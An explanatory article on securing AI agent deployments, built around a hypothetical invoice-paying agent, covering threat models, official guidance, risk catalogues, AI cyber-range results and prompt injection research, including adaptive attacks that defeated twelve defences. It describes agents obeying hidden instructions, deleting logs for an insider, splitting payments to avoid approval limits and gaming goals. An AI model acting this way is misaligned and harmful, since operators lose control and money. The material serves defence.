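# Cybersecurity and Safety Environments for Deploying AI

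## What a secure and safe deployment environment is

The deployment environment of an AI model is everything outside the model that determines what it can read, do and affect, and how people check and undo its actions. Part of it is software, such as the programs that connect a model to a mailbox or a bank account. The rest is the staff who oversee the system, the permissions they grant and the rules they work under. Security is protection against harm that an adversary intends. Safety also covers unintended harm, such as harm caused by mistakes. Companies have protected ordinary software in both senses for decades. An AI model adds a component whose behaviour no programmer wrote out as rules, and which now often takes actions as well as answering questions.

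### From a language model to an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that computes a likely continuation of a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its behaviour comes from the model weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training on a very large body of text and then usually leave unchanged. The main difference between uses is the text in the context window, which holds the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. This text includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, any attached document and the output so far.

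A model on its own can only produce text. To let it act, engineers surround it with software that scans its output for requests in an agreed format. If the output contains a request to search a contract archive, for example, the software runs the search and puts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. A function the software can run this way is called a tool. Memory is a store outside the model that holds notes on earlier work, which the software copies back into the context window.

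An AI agent is an AI system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's May 2026 guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six national cyber agencies describe such a system as an LLM combined with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. They contrast it with generative AI, whose text and images go to a person who decides what to do with them. "AI system" is the broader term for a model together with the software, data, tools and people it works with, and one model can be part of thousands of different systems.

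Suppose a model produces a request to pay 18,400 euros to a paper supplier. In a chat window without tools, the request is a line of text that a clerk may follow, correct or ignore. In a system with a payment tool and a bank login, the same output from the same model moves the money before anyone has read it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a similar case, in which an agent that installs security patches has permission to write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Without write access to the logs, the same model given the same request would have received an error.

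An environment that contains one model may not contain a more capable one. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three US agencies advised operators in October 2026 to build controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. An operator who switches to a stronger model therefore has reason to test the environment again, even if nothing else has changed.

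### Security and safety

Consider a company whose agent reads vendors' emails, looks up contracts and pays invoices. Three things go wrong there in one month.

- A thief copies the agent's login key from a badly protected file, and the company cancels the key before the thief has used it. This is a security failure only: a defence against an adversary gave way, and no harm came of it.
- A vendor sends a reminder about an unpaid invoice. The agent treats the reminder as a second invoice and pays twice. This is a safety failure only, because nobody attacked anything.
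- A fraudster writes in a vendor's name to announce a new bank account, and the agent pays the next invoice into it. This is both.

Safety is the broader term, so every security failure that causes harm is also a safety failure. The two are still worth separating, mainly because evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. If an agent misreads one invoice in a thousand at random, the company can estimate the yearly loss and decide whether to accept it. But a fraudster who finds the one layout in a thousand that the agent misreads can send it every day, so a low error rate in ordinary testing is weak evidence about attacks, even though it is good evidence about accidents.

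Official sources classify AI failures and incidents slightly differently. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, divides AI failures into unintentional ones, such as user error, data drift (input that gradually becomes less like the training data) and unauthorised decisions, and intentional ones, such as data poisoning and model extraction. The US agencies' October practices classify incidents by the role of the AI system. In a cybersecurity incident, according to the National Law Review, a system or its information is the target. In a "control incident", the AI system is the source. An agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions. If an attacker induces an action, for example through instructions hidden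 in an email, it counts as instructed and is therefore not a control incident.

These definitions leave a gap when applied to the invoice agent. If the agent splits a large invoice in two, unprompted, to stay under an approval limit, it has plainly caused a control incident. The double payment is harder to classify because nobody attacked the system and the agent bypassed no control, unless "implicit" policies are read broadly enough to include a rule no one thought to write down. But the double payment is probably the more likely event at most companies, so "safety", in the broad sense, has to cover it.

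The two also depend on each other, though unevenly. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published with partners in 2023, calls cyber security a necessary precondition for the safety of AI systems. That seems right for the invoice agent, because even careful instructions can't make it pay the correct account if strangers can edit the vendor records. The reverse does not hold, since a company could keep every intruder out and still pay an invoice twice.

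Security engineers protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody can alter data or programs without authorisation, and availability means that the system works when people need it. The first aim of *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies, was to improve all three in AI systems. For the invoice agent, this means keeping contract prices confidential, preventing unauthorised changes to the account numbers in vendor records, and being able to pay on the due date. These aims can conflict, since a company that halts the agent at every doubtful invoice protects integrity but pays its suppliers late.

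### The procurement agent

The invoice agent is a simpler version of a hypothetical scenario that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote as a warning. In it, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract archive, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate, because every action ran under the agent's own identity.

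In the simpler version, a manufacturing company runs an LLM that another firm developed, on servers in its own private cloud. One invoice goes through the system like this:

1. An email arrives with a PDF invoice. A converter from an outside supplier turns the PDF into text.
2. The agent's software places the email and the invoice text in the context window, after the company's standing instructions.
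3. The model produces a request to search the contract archive. The software runs the search and adds the contract to the window.
4. The model's output compares the price with the contract and requests the vendor's record, which holds the account number.
5. The model produces a payment request. The payment tool sends the order to the bank.
6. The agent emails a confirmation to the vendor, and the software saves a note in memory for the next invoice.

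The assets, or things worth protecting, are the money in the account, the contract terms, the vendors' bank details, the agent's login keys, the logs and the model weights, which sit on the company's own servers. The inputs are the standing instructions, emails and attachments, contracts, vendor records, memory notes and whatever the tools return. The agent has tools to read and send email, convert PDFs, search contracts, look up vendors and order payments.

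At first the company has protected almost none of this. One login opens every system, the tools run any request the model produces, and nobody checks a payment before it is sent. The agencies would object to using an agent here at all, since they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and paying invoices unattended is not such a task. A cautious company would let the agent draft the payment and have a clerk send it.

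A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the owner trusts to different degrees. Protections belong at these points because a check there can stop a problem on one side from reaching the other. The procurement agent has at least six trust boundaries.

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Why trust differs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside world to mailbox | Emails, PDF invoices | Anyone can write to the address |
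| Converter to agent | Text of invoices | Another company maintains the converter |
| Stored and incoming text to context window | Emails, contracts, vendor records, memory notes | Strangers' words end up beside the company's instructions |
| Model output to tools | Requests to search, send and pay | The output may rest on an error or on a stranger's text, while the tools act with the company's authority |
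| Company to bank | Payment orders | The bank sees a valid login and cannot see the reason for the payment |
| Agent to staff and other agents | Reports that an invoice is in order | The recipients may rely on them without checking |

A boundary shows the company where to check, but it also needs a threat model to decide what to check for. A threat model states what the company is protecting, from whom, and what access and skill it assumes those people have. Here it might include an outsider who can send email and knows a vendor's name but has no login, an attacker who has broken into the converter's supplier, and an employee with ordinary access who wants a false invoice paid. It might exclude a foreign intelligence service that can tamper with hardware, but the document should show that this was a deliberate decision. The NSA and its partners advise an organisation to demand a threat model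 from the AI system's primary developer and to use it in planning its own protections. The developer's threat model cannot be enough for this company, because the developer has never seen its vendor records or its bank's rules. The NCSC also asks organisations to assess what happens if an AI component "behaves unexpectedly", so the document should cover the double payment even though no attacker is involved.

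The attack surface is the sum of the points at which an attacker could put something into the system, take something out or gain control of a part. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners stress that every component of an agent enlarges it. Memory is easy to overlook. A false note stored today can mislead the agent next month, even if someone has since deleted the email it came from. A company can shrink the attack surface by leaving out components the agent does not need. For example, an agent that does not need to remember past invoices can do without the memory.

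Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protections are in place. Suppose the company requires a clerk's approval for every payment above 500 euros. The fraudster can still request several payments of 490 euros. The company may decide that this loss is tolerable, or lower the limit and pay for more of the clerk's time, but it cannot eliminate the risk as long as the agent makes payments. The NSA and its partners want organisations to document the residual risk, along with the threats, the potential impacts and their acceptance of the risk, and to keep the system within the risk tolerance of the IT environment that hosts it.

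### Official guidance since 2023

The first official documents covered the organisations that build and supply AI systems, later ones covered those that install them, and recent ones cover the agent itself.

Britain's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the 2023 guidelines that November, with agencies from 16 other countries. In June, the NCSC's chief executive, Lindy Cameron, had warned against retrofitting security into AI systems years later. The guidelines accordingly cover a system's whole life in four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They place most of the responsibility on providers because users rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. Agents were a marginal concern, though one item in the design chapter advises restricting what AI components can do when they amend files or send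 output to external systems.

In April 2024 the NSA and its partners expanded the last two stages for organisations that run AI systems built by others, on their own premises or in a private cloud. Their first group of recommendations explicitly covers the deployment environment's governance, architecture and configuration. Much of the advice is ordinary IT security, including the recommendation that whoever is responsible for the organisation's cyber security should also be responsible for the AI system's. There they treat the model largely as a valuable asset to protect from theft and tampering. They mention prompt injection only in brackets; in this attack, text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

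*US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes two narrower guides that followed in 2025, one on AI in operational technology (the systems that run physical equipment) and one on securing the data that AI systems use. The six agencies published their guide to agents on 1 May 2026. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* calls it the first on that subject from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and says it makes over 100 recommendations in 30 pages.

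The NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the US practices on control incidents on 16 October 2026, five months after the guide. The National Law Review overlooks the guide when it presents the practices as the first government effort on the risks of agentic AI. The practices are voluntary and mainly address the training and evaluation of agents, though deployers can apply them too. The original text uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces this to an executive order on official vocabulary, so the term does not indicate how capable a system is.

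NIST has since reported on its May 2026 workshop, which had more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants found that conventional monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, and that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected services. NIST plans to update existing federal guidance in response. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported that CISA gave advice in December on containing attackers' AI-driven intrusions into government and critical infrastructure.

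## The threats it guards against

The company with the invoice agent can sort the threats in its threat model by source. An outsider may attack the system, a user may misuse it, a supplier or employee may tamper with its parts, or the system itself may act beyond what anyone intended. Each kind requires different access, so each encounters the company's defences at a different point.

### Where threats start

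An outsider with very little access can attempt prompt injection by getting text into the agent's context window, either by email or on a web page the agent opens. This puts anything the agent can read or spend at risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts caused an AI assistant to leak data. An outsider can also break into the company's network by conventional means, without going through the agent, which puts the login keys and model weights at risk too.

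A user who misuses the system already has a login and asks for something the operator would forbid. The victim is often a third party. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. They told the model that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. At the manufacturing company, misuse would more likely mean a clerk asking the agent for contract prices that the clerk isn't allowed to see.

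Tampering takes more access, because the attacker has to change part of the system, such as the model, a tool or a stored record. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation adds another firm's scheduling component to its customer-support agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component and reaches account-management functions by exploiting permissions that the agent stored at start-up. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, putting customers' data and money at risk. An employee who can edit the manufacturing company's vendor records could do similar damage by changing one account number.

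The AI system itself can cause harm using only the access the operator gave it. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. The agencies call this specification gaming, meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The double payment is another example of harm from the system itself, although it is a plain mistake. Anything the agent has permission to change is at risk, so the company can use the agent's permissions to identify possible accidents.

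### Five risk groups

In their May 2026 guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sort risks mainly by the weakness in the system, regardless of who exploits it, because where a threat starts does not explain why it succeeds. They use five groups (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability) and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone else can act under its identity. The procurement agent, for example, has a single login for email, contracts, vendor records and the bank. The agencies also mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. A thief with the procurement agent's login key would be hard to notice, because detection software usually learns what normal activity looks like, and paying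 invoices is normal for this agent.

Engineers create design and configuration risks when they build the system. For example, if the software checks each morning which vendors the agent may pay, and a clerk blocks a vendor at noon, the agent can keep paying that vendor until the next morning. The agencies therefore recommend checking permissions at every request. They also warn against outdated lists of permitted actions and poor segmentation, which lets an intruder in one part of a network move easily to the others.

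Behaviour risks concern the actions a model chooses. If the agent's standing instructions are to minimise overdue invoices, it might mark disputed invoices as settled. The agencies also count deception and unplanned abilities as behaviour risks. They warn that an agent may behave differently under evaluation, which weakens any test the company runs before deployment. They put prompt injection in this group too, which is rather confusing because the group then includes both agents that go wrong on their own and agents that someone has manipulated.

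Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. For example, a warehouse agent might treat the procurement agent's report that an invoice for paper is in order as proof that the paper has arrived. A budgeting agent might then rely on the warehouse agent's stock figures. One false report would spread through the company's records, and each record would appear to confirm the others. An attacker can also exploit how agents choose tools by publishing a malicious tool with a persuasive description or a name close to that of a legitimate tool. According to the agencies, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

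Accountability risks make it hard to find out why something happened. After a wrong payment, the company would have to determine whether the fault lay in the converter's text, an old memory note or the model's comparison with the contract. Running the same invoice again might not help, because a model can act differently on the same input. The agencies also place factual errors in this group, partly because an agent's output often does not show whether a statement came from a document or from the model's internal knowledge. Poor records rarely cause losses directly, but they can let a loss continue for months.

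The groups of risks overlap so much that they work better as a checklist than as a classification. For example, the agencies list their procurement scenario under privilege, but it also involves design, structure and accountability, because the attacker gets in through a poorly protected tool, the other agents trust the procurement agent's output, and the logs look legitimate. The agencies do not rank the risks by likelihood, and they refer readers to other catalogues for the details of attackers' methods.

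### What other classifications cover

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker can have four goals against generative AI: to make the system unavailable, to make it produce wrong results, to extract private information, or to get around the owner's restrictions on its use. The attacker may be able to alter the training data, the model itself, or the documents the model reads while running ("resource control"), or may only be able to send the model requests ("query access").

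A fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice, for example, has resource control and is attempting an integrity violation. This description is more precise than any of the agencies' five groups, and it identifies the capability that the company would have to take away. Vendors must be able to send invoices, so the company has to limit what the agent can do after reading one instead. The taxonomy leaves out failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. Vassilev and colleagues also cover agents only briefly and say that security research on them is in its early stages.

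ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use, along with countermeasures and case studies. Tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, and techniques are ways of achieving them. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the May 2026 release had 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques. Two of the tactics are specific to AI. One is gaining access to a model, which can mean anything from sending queries to holding the weights. The other is preparing an attack, for instance by training a substitute model offline and practising on it. Defenders can use the catalogue to find the steps that attackers cannot easily do without. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified several such "chokepoint" techniques.

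*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project ending with the April release expanded ATLAS's coverage of agents and LLMs, adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. The agencies' criticism was therefore already somewhat out of date in May, when their guide said that ATLAS focused on LLM vulnerabilities and might miss attacks unique to agents. But ATLAS still catalogues only what adversaries do, so it excludes mistakes such as an agent paying an invoice twice.

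The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes lists of common software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The ten entries are:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
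8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these are not theoretical risks, though they named an incident for only six of them when they announced the list. The tenth entry, rogue agents, is the broadest. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes these agents as "compromised or misaligned", so the entry covers both agents that an attacker controls and agents that misbehave on their own.

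The differences are easiest to see with four events at the manufacturing company.

| Event | Agencies' guide | NIST taxonomy | ATLAS | OWASP list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an invoice change the payee | Behaviour, privilege | Indirect prompt injection | Covered | Agent goal hijack |
| An intruder alters the PDF converter | Design, structure | Covered only if the attack exploits the model | Covered | Supply chain |
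| The agent splits an invoice, unprompted, to avoid an approval limit | Behaviour | Out of scope | Out of scope | Rogue agents |
| The agent pays a reminder as a second invoice | Accountability, behaviour | Out of scope | Out of scope | No clear entry |

Only the agencies' guide covers the double payment, and it does so loosely. A company that built its threat model from the other three catalogues would prepare well for fraud but probably neglect ordinary mistakes.

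### The deleted firewall logs

The case of the update agent that deleted firewall logs for a malicious insider outside the privileged IT group is harder to classify. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list it under behaviour, but it could also count as an attack or a permission error.

The incident was an attack in the sense that a person intended the harm, but it took almost no skill. The insider needed only what NIST calls query access and asked for the deletion in plain words.

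The agent had write access to the firewall logs, which it did not need to install patches. The software also carried out the request without checking whether the person making it was allowed to have logs deleted. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone without certain privileges gets a component that has them to act on their behalf. The agencies describe the same pattern in their section on privilege, so it is odd that this case is not there.

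This could count as a behavioural failure, because a sensible administrator would have questioned the request. Deleting firewall logs has nothing to do with installing a patch, and it is what an intruder would want. A better model might have refused. But if an authorised administrator had sent the same request because the disk was full, deleting old logs might have been right. The model could have told the two cases apart only if the software had supplied the requester's identity and rights. Even then, the logs' safety would have depended on the model's judgement, which a more carefully worded request might have changed.

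The cause of the deletion is therefore best described as a "permission error", although an attack triggered it. Removing the agent's write access would have made the deletion impossible, while better training would only have made it less likely. The agencies likewise recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review every request to delete them. A company that treats the deletion as a behavioural failure may wait for the developer to improve the model, even though its own administrators could correct the permission the same day.

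### How AI has strengthened attackers

A threat model also includes the attackers' level of skill, which AI has made harder to estimate. Anthropic estimated that its model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. The company also reported that the model sometimes claimed to have found login details that did not work. These are Anthropic's own assessments of an attack that used its product against other organisations.

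The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models' hacking abilities in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. AISI found that it completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

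By May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In December the institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
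| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempt succeeded |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three completions to six could be partly chance. But the newer version also solved a range that no model had solved before, and AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can bring notable gains. AISI also raised its estimate of how fast models in general are improving. It tracks the length of the cyber tasks they can complete, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes in terms of the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February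 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

Unlike The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, Zero Energy has no planted route through it. The institute spent five months on it with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to recover the research section's administrator password in the hashed, or scrambled, form that Windows stores.

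GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

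The institute had hardened this network, but no security team watched for alerts, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A capable team would have had many chances to notice the attacker during fifteen hours of experiments on protected services, though the test cannot show whether it would have. Help Net Security lists several other conditions that helped the models. The institute had disabled their safeguards against misuse. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the result is weak evidence about whether they could have done so.

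Other differences make the test harder than a real attack. The range had no users to deceive and none of the old equipment that most companies accumulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the range may be more secure than many live networks. He also cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute regards its figures as "a floor, not a ceiling", and larger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

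There is less evidence from real networks. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget reports that an AI-assisted attack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. These reports suggest that attackers now use AI against governments, but do not establish how much AI added to what the attackers could already do.

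The tests are reason enough for the manufacturing company to revise its threat model. It can still exclude an intelligence service that tampers with hardware, but it can no longer assume that an outsider without a login lacks the skill to move through its network, even if public models refuse many requests for help with such attacks. Such an intruder could use the invoice agent's login key to open the mailbox, the contract archive and the bank account, without having to deceive the agent. The NCSC advises organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

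## Prompt injection, or data taken for instructions

A fraudster can attempt prompt injection on the invoice agent by emailing it an invoice that contains instructions. Security engineers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker places the text in something the system processes and never uses the system directly. The attack resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers have learned to prevent, so they may hope the same remedy will work here.

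### Why databases have a cure

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a web page lets staff look up a vendor by name, and a careless programmer builds the command by pasting whatever the user types between two quotation marks. Someone types a name, a closing quotation mark and a second command that deletes the vendor table. The database receives a single piece of text, reads the quotation mark as the end of the name, and runs what follows.

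With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database determines the command's structure before it receives the name as a separate value. If that value contains quotation marks and commands, the database searches for a vendor with that exact text as its name. This works without anyone recognising the attack, so it also stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

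David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay the NCSC published in December 2025, that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because a language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. The standing instructions, the vendor's email and the invoice all enter the context window as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes the next token from all of them. Software can put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model likely to treat the text after a marker differently, but nothing enforces the distinction.

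The agent's job makes separating instructions from data even harder. A database lookup has the same structure whatever the name is, but the agent is useful because its next step depends on what it reads. Invoices are full of legitimate instructions that the agent should follow, such as to quote a reference number or pay by the 30th, so a rule to ignore every instruction in an invoice would break the system. The company wants the agent to follow only the requests the company would approve of, which requires the agent to judge what each request means.

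### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". The idea of a confused deputy comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it recorded statistics there, and that directory also held the billing file. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing information.

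The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its owner, and no way to state which one it was using for a particular write. The code had been correct until Tymshare added the permission. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already holding one.

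Like the compiler, the invoice agent serves two masters, since it holds the company's bank login while it works on text from a vendor. Hardy could repair the compiler because each write in its code served a known purpose, so a programmer could attach the right authority to it. But an LLM generates a payment request from its whole context window, and nothing in the request reliably shows whether the company's instructions or the vendor's text produced it. This is why David C thinks engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection.

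### One attempt and a hundred

The argument for limiting the damage in the system's design has three premises:

1. The model reads instructions and data as one stream of tokens.
2. A defence that relies on the model's own reading therefore works only with some probability.
3. Attackers can adapt their text and try again.

If these claims are true, some risk remains no matter how well the developer trains the model, so the company has to limit what a successful injection can do.

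The third premise matters because small probabilities add up quickly. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, calls a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks "effectively worthless".

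Real attempts are not independent, though, and published tests show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's results for Anthropic's November 2025 model. VentureBeat took figures for its successor, Opus 4.6, from the system card, which is Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Anthropic published newer figures in the Claude Opus 5 system card in July 2026.

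| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

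The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, probably because test scenarios differ. If a model almost always resists in one scenario and often fails in another, the attacker's average success rate is moderate, but further attempts at the first scenario achieve little. The measured rates still rise steeply with the number of attempts, so a single-attempt figure is a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker.

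It is less certain that a real attacker can keep trying. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. A hundred strange invoices from one vendor should attract attention at the manufacturing company if somebody reviews them. But a fraudster could send one invoice to each of a hundred companies, so that each would see only one attempt. If the agent's model is publicly available, the fraudster could also test the attack on it first, though without the company's own instructions and records.

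### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Most defences try to help the model distinguish instructions from data. Marking puts special delimiters around part of the input so that the operator's text and text from outsiders look different to the model. Instruction-hierarchy training ranks the operator's standing instructions above the user's requests, and both above documents and tool results. Developers train the model on conflicts between these sources and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. A detection filter is a separate model that classifies incoming text as harmless or suspicious before the main model acts on it.

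Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences, including examples of marking, training and filtering. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They objected to the usual static test, which runs a fixed set of known attacks against a new defence, because it mainly measures whether the defence stops old attacks. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

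Their attacks all followed the same loop. A person or program proposed several texts, scored how close each came to the goal, kept the best and used them to write the next batch. In one version an evolutionary search chose the texts and an LLM varied them. In another, reinforcement learning (training by reward) improved the LLM that wrote the attacks. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

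Ten of the twelve defences were meant at least partly for prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the input with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
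| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the input | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address harmful requests from users, and adaptive attacks beat them at least 96 per cent of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

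The successful attacks show why these defences failed. Some presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, so repeating the user's request did not help. Those that succeeded against specially trained models usually imitated the operator's instructions. Many of the texts that passed the filters looked like routine office procedure, and a stricter filter would also have blocked ordinary messages. This would be a serious problem for the invoice agent, which mostly reads routine office procedure.

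Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, let them see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster who emails the company sees only a payment, a reply or nothing. The results therefore do not predict how often real attacks would succeed, and the researchers warn against using the percentages to compare the defences. The results do show that none of the twelve defences is a security boundary in the way that a parameterised query is. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, which seems fair.

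### Newer models resist better

The best objection is that the twelve defences are old and models have improved. Anthropic's July 2026 system card supports this objection. The company tested Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, against attackers that had refined their methods on the same kinds of task. The figures below are for both models with extended reasoning on.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Opus 5 without safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
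|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
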